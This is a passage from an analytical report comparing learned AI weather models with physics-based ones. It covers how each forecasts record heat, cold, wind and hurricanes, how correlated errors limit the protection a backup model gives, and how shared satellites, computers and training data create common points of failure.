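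The score most favourable to learned models can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, while many emergency managers would want roughly the reverse. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not suit such users. A service using Aurora could, for example, issue a warning whenever the forecast comes within 2 degrees of the record, which would catch more records but raise more false alarms. Since the models contain similar information about extremes, much of the apparent advantage of HRES may come from how readily each model forecasts a record.

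### What ensembles do with records

Ensembles avoid much of this difficulty because they give a probability instead of a single temperature. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They examined forecasts of land temperatures throughout 2022, made up to five days ahead, and defined a record as any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

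The main measure of how well a model forecast records was the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. The score includes all the days without a record, so false alarms make it worse. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better.

They also counted how often a record was hotter than every ensemble member, in which case a forecaster would have had no hint of it. This happened for 39–45% of records with the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast 36 and 12 hours ahead.

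A standard statistical correction, fitted to the physics-based ensemble's past errors, closed part of this gap. It cut the ensemble's misses to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble forecast records too often and still had a worse Brier score than both learned ensembles. Anyone keeping a physics-based model as a fallback should therefore keep the correction running too, because the raw output is much worse at warning of record heat.

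The results also depend on which dataset is used as the truth. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 record-breaking cases and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis for their main results. When they switched to ERA5, the learned ensembles lost much of their lead, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC.

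A further check used readings from 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles again had better Brier scores for records than the physics-based ensemble, by 7–10% at 72 hours and 16–19% at 84 hours. But 50–52% of the station records were still hotter than every learned member's forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses are probably due to local conditions that a global grid can't show, but they still matter to power grid operators.

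Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on cold and wind as well as heat. They used a coarser 1.5-degree grid, forecast up to ten days ahead, and checked the results mostly against ERA5. Their main score measures only the part of the forecast beyond the old record, but it includes every day. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles beat the physics-based one by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. By day ten, the leads had shrunk to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

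They then raised the threshold above the old record, in steps based on how much the yearly extremes normally vary at each place. For heat, the learned models' lead grew as the threshold rose, reaching 55–62% at two standard deviations above the record, again two days ahead. If there were a ceiling on what these models could forecast, their lead would be expected to shrink.

The heat result is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 28 cases of heat went that far past the record and most of the gain came from days when no such heat occurred. The physics-based ensemble had forecast such heat about eight times too often, so the result mainly shows that the learned ensembles raised fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble, though scoring only those cases favors models that forecast extremes too often, a problem known as the forecaster's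 dilemma.

Wessel and colleagues, by contrast, found that the physics-based ensemble forecast heat records too rarely. The difference may arise because they checked forecasts against a different dataset and didn't look as far beyond the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that defining records with ERA5 may put the physics-based ensemble at a disadvantage, because its typical temperatures differ from ERA5's. Some of the learned models' lead may therefore come from the choice of dataset.

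The result for cold is stronger. In the 203 cases where cold went equally far past the record, WeatherNext 2's average error on the part of the forecast beyond the threshold was 0.38 degrees, compared with 0.74 for the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2 did slightly worse on days without such cold, but its gain on the actual events outweighed this.

Wind is harder for learned models. Three of the four learned ensembles beat the physics-based one at the record level, but two of them were about 5% worse than it for the most extreme winds at ten days. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, was worse throughout. Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated part of Zhang's test of single forecasts for 2020. For temperature, which forecast was more accurate depended on the dataset used as the truth. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors whichever dataset they used.

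### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Hurricanes provide a test on live forecasts. After each season, the US National Hurricane Center checks its forecasts of storm track (the path of the storm's centre) separately from those of intensity (its strongest sustained wind). The 2025 Atlantic season was demanding. It had three Category 5 hurricanes, the second-highest number on record after 2005, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

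Google DeepMind's learned model forecast storm tracks most accurately, according to ClickOrlando's *The future of forecasting* (2026), which summarises the Center's report. The Center's official forecasts, which its staff write after comparing many models, were also more accurate than their 2020–2024 average at every range. The physics-based GFS performed poorly that year. Its average track error five days ahead was 360 nautical miles (about 670 km), compared with 165 (about 300 km) for DeepMind's model, according to preliminary figures in *Google’s new hurricane model was breathtakingly good this season*.

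Forecasters used DeepMind's learned model during Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025. Four days before landfall, the official track forecast was off by only 11 nautical miles. According to NOAA slides, DeepMind's track was comparable to the official one or slightly better, and considerably better than any other individual model's. DeepMind's forecasts also gave National Hurricane Center staff extra confidence to issue unusually aggressive warnings, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025).

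Intensity was harder for everyone to forecast. The official forecast's errors were much larger than normal, largely because so many storms strengthened rapidly. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports from the Center's chart that DeepMind still had the most skill at most ranges, followed by the official forecast, with the GFS and ECMWF's physics-based model last. Global physics-based models don't capture the fine detail that controls a hurricane's strength, so the GFS would make a poor fallback for forecasting hurricane winds, whatever advantage its equations might offer in principle.

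The available figures for 2026 cover only track forecasts up to 6 September. They come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, and combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's model was again more accurate than every other publicly available model and the official forecast, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The Center published its 2025 report in March 2026, so its report on the 2026 season is probably some months away.

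DeepMind's success on storm intensity doesn't extend to all learned models. NOAA's learned AIGFS was somewhat worse than the GFS at forecasting intensity at launch. Chalumeau and colleagues tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms around the world in 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than ECMWF's ensemble did. But the strongest winds it predicted were too weak for much of the forecast, while the ECMWF ensemble's stayed within 10% of the reference.

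That reference was ECMWF's own operational analysis, which favours ECMWF's model. Chalumeau and colleagues also suspect that FGN is still influenced by ERA5, where cyclone winds are too weak, even though FGN's developers later fine-tuned it on operational analyses. If they are right, the fault comes from the physics-based record FGN learned from, and better training data might fix it.

### How the argument stands for each hazard

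The argument that learned models miss extremes has weakened most for heat, where the best learned ensembles now forecast local records at least as well as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. That result doesn't cover services that rely on a single learned forecast, such as the European flood system described earlier, which uses AIFS Single.

The evidence on cold is less settled. Garg and colleagues found that learned models underestimated two cold spells, including the Texas freeze of February 2021, more than two heatwaves. But conference slides by Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which learned models forecast that winter's big North American storm well and did worse than HRES on the Pacific Northwest heatwave. Van Velthoven's results favour learned ensembles on cold, but they cover only one year, and anyone forecasting winter electricity demand would want more evidence than that.

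The case for keeping physics-based models is stronger for wind, particularly for predicting how strong a record wind will be and for forecasting the most extreme winds more than a few days ahead. There is little case left for keeping them for hurricane tracks, at least where forecasters have access to DeepMind's model. The case for hurricane intensity depends on which learned model a service would use and which physics-based one it would keep. None of this evidence tests how the models would handle a storm stronger than any in the archive, because Category 5 hurricanes, though rare, have happened before.

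Extreme rain matters most to reservoir engineers, but there is little evidence on how well learned models forecast it. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, compared learned forecasts of the Indian monsoon with rain gauges. The models followed the season's rainfall well but tended to forecast too much light rain and too little heavy rain. GraphCast underestimated the extremes in all four regions studied, while the AIFS came closest to the gauges. The rainfall comparison used gauges and ERA5, so it doesn't show whether a physics-based forecast would have predicted the heavy rain.

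*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) included both HRES and rainfall. After statistical correction, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings across pressure, temperature, wind and rain, and the ranking hardly changed at record-breaking thresholds. But these results measure how informative a forecast could be after an ideal correction. A flood agency would have to learn that correction from past cases, and it has very few involving record rain.

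The October studies of heat, cold and wind records all rely on data from 2022, and their ensemble comparisons don't include ECMWF's learned ensemble, AIFS ENS. They also compare each learned model separately with a physics-based one. A service that replaced its physics-based ensemble with two learned ones would need to know whether both would miss the same record.

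## How much protection a second model gives when errors are correlated

A second model protects against the first one's mistakes only if it gets those cases right. Its average accuracy doesn't show whether it does, because two models that each miss few dangerous events may miss mostly the same ones.

### The chance that both miss

Suppose one system misses a fraction p₁ of dangerous events and another misses p₂. Go through the events one by one and, for each system, write 1 for a miss and 0 for a correct warning. The correlation r between the two columns of numbers is:

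r = (P(both miss) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The top line is the gap between how often the systems actually miss together and how often they would by chance. The bottom line puts that gap on a common scale, where 0 means that the misses are independent. Rearranging gives the number an emergency manager needs:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If each system misses 5% of events and the misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25% of events. If the correlation r is 0.2, the second term adds 0.2 × 0.0475 and the total rises to 1.2%, which makes joint misses almost five times as common.

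The table gives the percentage of dangerous events that both systems miss when the first one misses 5%.

| Second system misses | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

An older system that misses 10% of events, but independently of the first, reduces joint misses to 0.5%, less than half the figure for a second good system with r = 0.2. Even an independent system that misses 20% gives slightly fewer joint misses than the second good system. However, the 10% system loses its advantage once its correlation with the main system exceeds only about 0.11, so a service that keeps an old model for diversity should check that it errs on different days from the main system.

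When both systems miss the same fraction p of events, the chance that the second misses an event the first has missed is p + r(1 − p), where r is the correlation between their misses. For p = 5% and r = 0.2, that chance is 24%. If developers improve both systems until each misses only 1% and r stays the same, it is still 21%. Better models make misses rarer, but once p is small, the share of the first model's misses that the second catches can rise substantially only if r falls.

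All this applies when both systems are running and one of them is wrong. If a software fault takes the main system down for an hour, protection depends on the fallback's own miss rate, unless the same fault or missing input has stopped the fallback too.

### What acting on either warning costs

The 1.2% assumes that someone acts whenever either system gives a warning, which also means acting on the false alarms of both.

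Suppose 20 of 1,000 forecasts come before a dangerous event, and each system raises a false alarm on 3% of the other 980. One system alone catches 19 of the 20 events and raises about 29 false alarms. If staff act on an alarm from either system, and r is 0.2 for both misses and false alarms, they catch another 0.76 events on average and respond to about 23 more false alarms. Each extra event caught therefore comes with about 30 extra false alarms.

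That ratio of 30 extra false alarms per extra catch doesn't depend on r if misses and false alarms are equally correlated, because a higher r then reduces both in the same proportion. It depends mainly on how rare the event is. For very rare events, a second model therefore adds many false alarms for each extra catch, which is a serious drawback if a town is evacuated each time but a minor one if the response is to call a duty forecaster.

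A service could also act only when both systems issue a warning. In the example, this would cut false alarms from 29 to about 7 but raise misses from 5% to 8.8%. Before paying for a second system, the service should check how many more events it would catch by lowering the warning threshold on the first.

### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions at once and takes a majority vote. If each version failed rarely and independently, the vote would almost never be wrong.

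In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million test cases.

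The programs were individually reliable, with six never failing and the average version failing about 700 times in a million tests. But in 1,255 tests at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and in the worst tests eight failed at once. The finding that working separately didn't make the failures independent carries over to weather models, but there's no reason to expect the same factor of ten, which comes from one problem and one group of student programmers.

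Eckhardt and Lee had already given an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Write θ(x) for the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. If two teams work separately, their chance of both failing on that input is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

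P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

Here p is the average failure rate. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than p².

Suppose four in five dangerous storms are easy to forecast, and neither system ever misses them. Each system misses one in four of the remaining storms, independently of the other. Each then misses 5% of all dangerous storms, and both miss one-sixteenth of the hard fifth, or 1.25% of the total, which is equivalent to an r of about 0.21. This is five times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates, even though the systems share no data, code or staff.

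Littlewood and Miller extended the argument in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) to systems built by different methods, which may find different inputs hard:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

Covariance can also be negative. If the storms that are hard for one method are all easy for the other, the two systems in the example never miss the same storm, which is better than independence. This is the theoretical case for pairing a learned model with a physics-based one instead of another learned one. The contrast between heat and record winds in the previous section suggests that the two kinds of model may have different strengths. But a flood or wind warning concerns one hazard at a time, so the benefit for wind warnings, for example, depends on whether the two kinds of model find different windstorms hard.

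### What ten learned weather models share

Garg and colleagues, whose work on heatwaves and cold spells is discussed earlier, also measured how much error their ten learned models shared. They ran all ten from 30 starting dates across four seasons and looked mainly at the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of the large-scale flow about 5.5 km up.

They split each model's error into the average error of all ten, ē, and the part peculiar to that model, εₘ. Their ratio is:

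shared ratio = ‖ē‖² / (‖ē‖² + average of ‖εₘ‖²)

The double bars mean the error is squared and averaged over the globe. The ratio was about 0.50 one day ahead, 0.60 at five days and 0.62 at eight, then fell slightly to 0.59 at fifteen. For temperature 2 metres above the ground, which matters more to a grid operator, the ratio was about 0.56 one day ahead and stayed above 0.53.

Because the individual parts εₘ cancel out across the ten models, the denominator is the average squared error of a single model. The numerator is the squared error of the ten models' average forecast, so the ratio shows how much averaging helps. Ten models with independent errors of equal size would score 0.10, because averaging them would cut the squared error to a tenth. A score of 0.50 means that averaging only halves the squared error, as it would with two independent models. At five days, averaging the ten models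 reduces squared error about as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones would.

Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't help much either. If every pair of models has the same error correlation ρ, the ratio for M models is ρ + (1 − ρ)/M. A ratio of 0.50 with ten models implies that ρ is about 0.44, close to the average of 0.51 that Garg and colleagues measured directly. Even with unlimited models, the ratio would fall only to 0.44, the same as with 2.25 independent models.

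An error correlation of 0.5 isn't the same as r = 0.5 in the formula for misses, because only the largest errors cause misses. Suppose two models' errors follow a joint bell curve, and each model misses the 5% of events it underforecasts most. With an error correlation of 0.5, both models then miss 1.2% of events, the same as with r = 0.2 in the earlier example. With a correlation of 0.6, both miss about 1.6%. These figures are rough because Garg and colleagues compared maps of errors on a given day, while a town's protection depends on errors in one place over many days. Real misses could also overlap more than the bell curve predicts if models trained in similar ways smooth out the same extremes.

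The 0.50 includes error from chaos and from the starting conditions, so it overstates the share caused by faults common to learned models. In the earlier example of a pattern that leads to either 42 °C or 32 °C, all models trained on squared error should forecast 37 °C, so they all err by 5 degrees in the same direction. Ten perfect models trained this way would have a shared ratio of 1. The ten models tested also all started from the ERA5 reanalysis, so any error in its estimate of the atmosphere affected all their forecasts.

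Physics-based models started from the same analysis would share both of these causes. Garg and colleagues left out physics-based models, so their result doesn't show whether adding one would have lowered the ratio. It does show that a service shouldn't count ten agreeing learned forecasts as ten separate confirmations.

They also compared how much error the models had at each spatial scale. For features larger than about 2,000 km, all the models had similar amounts. Below about 800 km, graph neural networks such as AIFS and GraphCast resembled one another more than they resembled other designs. Choosing models with different designs may therefore add some diversity at smaller scales. But this comparison covers only the amount of error at each scale, and two models can have the same amount in different places.

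### When the shared error comes from training

A comparison organised through the World Meteorological Organization provides clearer evidence of a shared fault. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts from 11 institutions, made at three-day intervals through 2024. Ten of the institutions contributed physics-based models and six contributed learned ones.

The learned models are more closely related than the physics-based ones, whose designs vary widely. Five of the six learned models were trained on ERA5, and four of those five were then trained further on ECMWF's operational analyses. The Canadian, Japanese and American models all derive directly from GraphCast.

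This common background may show in the forecasts. In most of the learned models, the air about 5.5 km up grew steadily colder relative to the analyses as the forecast went on. Most of the physics-based models kept a steady temperature bias. Among those that drifted, Brazil's cooled substantially, while the British and German ones warmed slightly.

The German weather service's model, the only learned model not trained on ERA5, was trained on the service's own reanalysis, and its temperature bias stayed stable. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues suggest that the cooling may come from a mismatch between ERA5 and the analyses used in the second stage of training. One exception can't prove this, especially as the German model also differed in its grid and time step, but the explanation fits what happened when ECMWF changed its analysis in May 2026.

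A fault of this kind can also pass into a physics-based forecast. Canada's weather service runs a hybrid system that continually nudges the large-scale flow in its physics-based model towards the forecast from its learned model. The hybrid keeps much more small-scale detail than the learned model, but it picked up the same cooling. A service that runs a hybrid shouldn't count it as an independent check on the learned model that steers it.

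### Learned and physics-based models side by side

For a fallback, the most useful measurement would be how often a learned model and a physics-based one miss the same dangerous events. The earlier miss rates for heat records, 47% for HRES and 73% for Aurora, aren't enough to calculate this overlap. If the misses were independent, both models would have missed 34% of the records, but given these rates, the actual share could be anywhere from 20% to 47%.

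Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues at the University of Exeter and the Met Office come closer in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026). They measured how much different pairs of ensembles gain from the differences between their forecasts.

If one model forecasts 36 °C, another forecasts 40 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 39 °C, their squared errors are 9 and 1, an average of 5. The average of the two forecasts, 38 °C, has a squared error of 1. The improvement of 4 is a quarter of the squared difference between the two forecasts, and it would be the same whatever the actual temperature.

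So when models disagree, the blend's squared error is always lower than the average of its members' squared errors, but it can still be higher than the better member's. If the temperature had been 35 °C, the blend's squared error would have been 9 and the first model's only 1.

Sop Nkuiate and colleagues apply the same identity to probabilities, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). This takes the forecast chance of staying at or below each possible temperature, compares it with what happened and adds up the squared gaps. Lower is better. For two models with weights w₁ and w₂:

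CRPS of blend = w₁ · CRPS₁ + w₂ · CRPS₂ − w₁w₂ · D

Here D measures how far apart the two forecast distributions are. The last term is the gain from diversity.

They tested three ensembles on temperatures at British sites from November 2024 to January 2025. Two came from ECMWF: the physics-based IFS and its machine-learning counterpart. The third was MOGREPS-UK, the Met Office's physics-based ensemble, which runs on a grid of about 2 km. The better model in each pair got 80% of the weight. The figures below are for forecasts two days ahead.

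| Pair | Kinds of model | Gain from diversity |
|---|---|---:|
| MOGREPS-UK and AIFS | physics-based and learned | about 12% |
| MOGREPS-UK and IFS | both physics-based | about 11% |
| IFS and AIFS | physics-based and learned | about 9% |

Two physics-based models from different centres were more diverse than a physics-based and a learned model from the same centre. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues point out that AIFS learned from ERA5, which ECMWF made with the IFS, while the Met Office developed its model separately. In the researchers' blends, the difference between centres mattered more than whether a model was learned. This is a concern for anyone who relies on the IFS as the fallback for AIFS, because that pair was the least diverse of the three.

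The comparison isn't quite even, though, because both ECMWF ensembles were processed on the same coarse grid of about 28 km, with the same simple correction for the height of each site. MOGREPS-UK had a much finer grid and a correction based on the surrounding terrain. If a coarse grid places a valley station too high, both ECMWF forecasts will be wrong in the same way, and the pair will look less diverse than the models are.

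MOGREPS-UK also had only 18 members, while each of the others had 50. Even two identical models would appear to disagree a little, because each ensemble is a random sample. If both ensembles sampled exactly the right distribution, this effect would produce a gain of about 1.2% for a pair with 18 and 50 members, and 0.6% for a pair with 50 each. That explains roughly half a percentage point of the gap between the pairs, so most of the gap must have another cause.

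The gains in the table are also a poor guide to how the blends ranked overall. The pair of MOGREPS-UK and AIFS scored about the same as MOGREPS-UK and IFS, because the individual models' accuracy mattered much more than an extra 1% of diversity. Blending all three worked best, particularly from day two to day five. At longer range, a blend of just IFS and AIFS still beat either model on its own out to 15 days. Even the least diverse pair is therefore worth having, at least for the everyday winter temperatures this study measured. The study doesn't show how often both models would miss a dangerous cold spell.

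### How much of a hybrid's gain is size

NOAA's hybrid combines 31 learned forecasts with 31 physics-based ones. Its better scores may come from the two kinds of model making different errors, but they may also come from using 62 forecasts instead of 31.

The effect of size is easy to estimate for a well-behaved ensemble. If the members and the real outcome all come from the same distribution, with variance s², the average of M members has an expected squared error of:

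s² · (1 + 1/M)

The squared error is 1.032 s² for 31 members and 1.016 s² for 62, so doubling the ensemble reduces it by about 1.6%. The ideal CRPS improves by the same percentage.

Diversity can reduce error much more than size alone. If the average forecasts of the two sets have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, combining them multiplies the squared error by (1 + ρ)/2. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 5%, and 0.5 would reduce it by 25%. Any gain well above 2% is therefore hard to attribute to size alone, although it may partly come from widening an ensemble whose members were too close together.

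Comparing 62 members with 31 can't separate the two effects. NOAA could separate them by testing a mixed ensemble of 31 members, about half of each kind, or by running 62 learned forecasts and comparing them with the hybrid. The second test would need fairly little computing. It would also help NOAA decide whether to retire the physics-based model, because if 62 learned members matched the hybrid, the physics-based half would be adding little to ordinary scores.

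Even then, a large learned ensemble might give the wrong odds of an event hitting several places at once. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) presents a learned model that forecasts weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. The model was skilful at each gauge, but it captured how the gauges vary together less accurately than random draws from past data did. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, more training data didn't fix this problem, and physics-based forecasts didn't have it. An agency with enough pumps for two flooded harbours needs to know the chance that four will flood together, and adding ensemble members with the same fault won't correct that estimate.

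Bonte and Vannitsem (2026), in *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts*, compared ECMWF's learned and physics-based ensembles using 100 forecasts of the 500 hPa height from July to November 2025. For each forecast, they treated the differences among the 50 members as a set of directions in which the forecast might be wrong. The real error never lay entirely within the directions that either ensemble covered. The two sets of directions overlapped only partly, even though they represented the size and structure of the error about equally well.

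This suggests that each ensemble covers some possibilities that the other misses. But the directions an ensemble covers also depended heavily on its number of members. Even two batches of 50 members from the same model might overlap only partly, so part of the difference may again come from size.

### Whether every service should use the best model

So far, both models have belonged to the same service. A related problem arises when many separate organisations adopt the same model. Computer scientists call this *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

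In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed the effects of sharing an algorithm, using a model of two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's evaluator. The firms hire in turn, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

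If two hiring firms use the same algorithm, the second firm chooses from a list with the same mistakes as the first firm's. If they use separate evaluators, each list has more mistakes, but the mistakes differ, so the second firm adds new information. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that each firm can be better off switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though the two together make worse hires than if neither had switched. This can happen without any unusual shock or breakdown.

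Weather services face a similar incentive, although the theorem doesn't apply to them directly because they don't compete for a limited supply of candidates. A national service that replaces its own model with the world's most accurate learned one may improve its forecasts immediately. But part of the loss falls on its neighbours, who can no longer compare their forecasts with an independent one or borrow its analysis in an emergency. Each service has little reason to consider its neighbours' loss when choosing a model.

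Raghavan has since criticised the wider case against monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) respond to the most common objection to monoculture, that a candidate whom one firm's algorithm rejects will be rejected everywhere. They argue that this doesn't account for the number of jobs. If 90 firms hire one person each from 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If they do share one, the runner-up moves to the top of the next firm's list once the first firm hires its favourite.

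That reply works for jobs but not for flood warnings. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, someone is more likely to be hired when firms use a variety of algorithms. They reject this case because it would mean more jobs. But flood warnings are issued whenever a fixed score is passed, and their number isn't limited. A town therefore has a better chance of getting a warning if any of several different models can trigger it, though there will also be more false alarms.

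Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the argument about information. Several algorithms, each as good as the shared one, together contain more information than it does. But everyone could share one ensemble that combines them all, which would do at least as well and often better. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical in hiring, but combining models is routine in weather forecasting, as the Met Office's blends and NOAA's hybrid show.

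This answer supports sharing forecasts, but not switching off the models that produce them. The combined ensemble is good because its members differ, so someone has to keep funding the ones that look worse on their own. Hedden and Raghavan also note that an algorithm's faults are easier to find and correct when it is used everywhere. A learned model that dozens of services check every day may well have fewer undiscovered faults than dozens of models with a few users each.

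### Hard weather and shared faults

To measure monoculture, researchers have to decide how much agreement they would expect without it. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly, and independently, they will be both right or both wrong 82% of the time. Researchers often treat agreement above this level as a sign of monoculture, but models will also agree more than this if some questions are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies.

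In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much the choice of baseline matters, using language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One dataset had 72 models and about 14,000 questions, and the other had 451 models and about 12,000 questions. When the baseline accounted only for each model's ability, the models seemed strongly correlated. When it also accounted for each question's difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

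However, Jo and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a comparison limited to similar models can miss the correlation between them. When they included only OpenAI's models, there seemed to be almost no excess correlation, because questions that all of these models got wrong simply counted as hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models appeared once the comparison included other companies' models, which answered some of those questions correctly.

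The same problem applies to the ten weather models of Garg and colleagues. If all of them miss a storm, it may have been unpredictable, or they may all have learned the same error from ERA5. Only a model with different origins can help distinguish these explanations. A service that retires its last such model loses a way to detect errors that its remaining models share.

The raw rate of joint misses is the right measure of a town's flood risk, whatever causes them. The cause matters for what the service should do next. A second model will not help with a storm that nobody could have predicted, and the money would be better spent on raising the flood wall. But a different model could catch a fault that comes from shared training.

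Forecasts by language models raise the same difficulty. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models by now, to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions about world events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that consulting all three adds little to consulting one. But he calculates each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, and because the outcome of a question is the same for all three models, this creates some correlation by itself. Three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without any common influence. The correlation is a reason not to treat three chatbots as three independent opinions, but it doesn't show how much of their error comes from similar training.

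Training several models on the same data removes only some shared faults. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish errors caused by randomness in training from errors caused by the data. Repeating the training with different random settings can help with the first kind, but if the data contain no example of a case, every model has the same gap. They prove that, in the worst case, making such joint failures rarer requires more independent data.

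A learned weather model can't easily get more training data, since there is only one historical record. ECMWF's main training period covers 44 years. An event that happens on average once in 50 years has a 0.98⁴⁴ chance, about 41%, of being absent from it. For an event that happens once in a century, the chance is 64%. Training on another centre's reanalysis, as the German weather service did, may avoid errors that come from ERA5, but a reanalysis of the same years contains the same storms. Similar events elsewhere in the world can fill part of the gap, and a physics-based model is less affected by it.

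## Shared observations, computers and suppliers

A second model, even one with completely different faults, gives no protection against a failure that stops both models. Besides a model, the reservoir engineer's rainfall forecast relies on satellites, balloons, data networks, an analysis and a computer. A learned model and a physics-based one at the same centre usually share all of these.

### Two satellite systems and one power supply

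The US Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) has collected weather data for the military for more than 50 years. Hurricane forecasters particularly value its microwave instruments, because microwaves pass through cloud and show what is happening inside a storm, even at night. A Navy centre in Monterey, California, processes the data and sends them to NOAA.

In late June 2025, after the hurricane season had begun, NOAA gave users about a week's notice at most that the Navy centre would permanently stop supplying the satellite data by 30 June. According to NewsNation's *NOAA to discontinue some weather data, but delays cutoff* (2025), the Navy wanted to remove the processing system because of a "significant cybersecurity risk", but postponed the date to 31 July after a late request from NASA. Two days before the new deadline, NOAA announced that the data would keep coming, according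 to Axios' *NOAA will maintain vital satellite data used for hurricane forecasting* (2025). A Navy spokesperson quoted in Navy Times' *In reversal, Navy will share satellite data with NOAA until fall 2026* (2025) said the data would continue until the sensor failed or the programme formally ended in September 2026.

People disagreed about how much losing the DMSP data would matter. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist quoted in MeriTalk's *DoD Cutting Off Weather Satellite Data by End of July* (2025), estimated that the three DMSP satellites supply about half of the microwave scans that forecasters receive. Rick Spinrad, a former head of NOAA, expected forecasts of hurricane track and intensity to get worse. NOAA (2025) replied that DMSP was a single dataset in a "robust suite", and that its own satellites also carried a microwave sounder.

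Both sides could be right, because a global model draws on so many sources that losing one may barely affect it, while a forecaster watching a storm overnight needs frequent scans. If scans arrive every four hours on average and half of them stop, the average gap becomes eight hours, and a hurricane can strengthen a great deal in that time. The official hurricane forecasts were accurate in 2025, but the DMSP data kept arriving through the summer, so that season doesn't show whether forecasters could have done without it.

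By then the military had a newer microwave satellite, WSF-M, which became operational in April 2025. On 25 September 2025 a power problem at the Monterey centre cut off NOAA's data from both the old satellites and WSF-M, which had looked like a natural backup for them. When NOAA issued *SSMI/S and WSF-M Data Outage* (2025) almost a day later, it still had no estimate of when the data would return.

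A hypothetical example shows why a shared centre matters so much. Suppose two satellite systems are each unavailable 1% of the time, independently of each other, and one centre processes the data from both. Both systems will be unavailable at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If the centre is down 0.2% of the time, that adds about 17.5 hours a year. A third satellite system using the same centre would eliminate most of the 53 minutes but would not reduce the centre's downtime.

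### Fewer weather balloons

Weather balloons measure temperature, humidity and wind as they rise. The US National Weather Service normally launches them twice a day from more than 100 sites. After staff cuts in 2025, it dropped several launches during the tornado and hurricane seasons, according to Popular Science's *Weather forecasting improves with AI, but we still need humans*. Experts warned that forecasts could get worse, but the article gives no measurement of the effect.

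A forecasting centre could measure the effect of losing balloon data by taking a few past weeks for which it has the missing balloons' data, running its assimilation with and without that data, and comparing the forecasts. It should test the learned model and the physics-based one separately, because ECMWF's upgrade of May 2026 showed that a change in the analysis can help one and harm the other.

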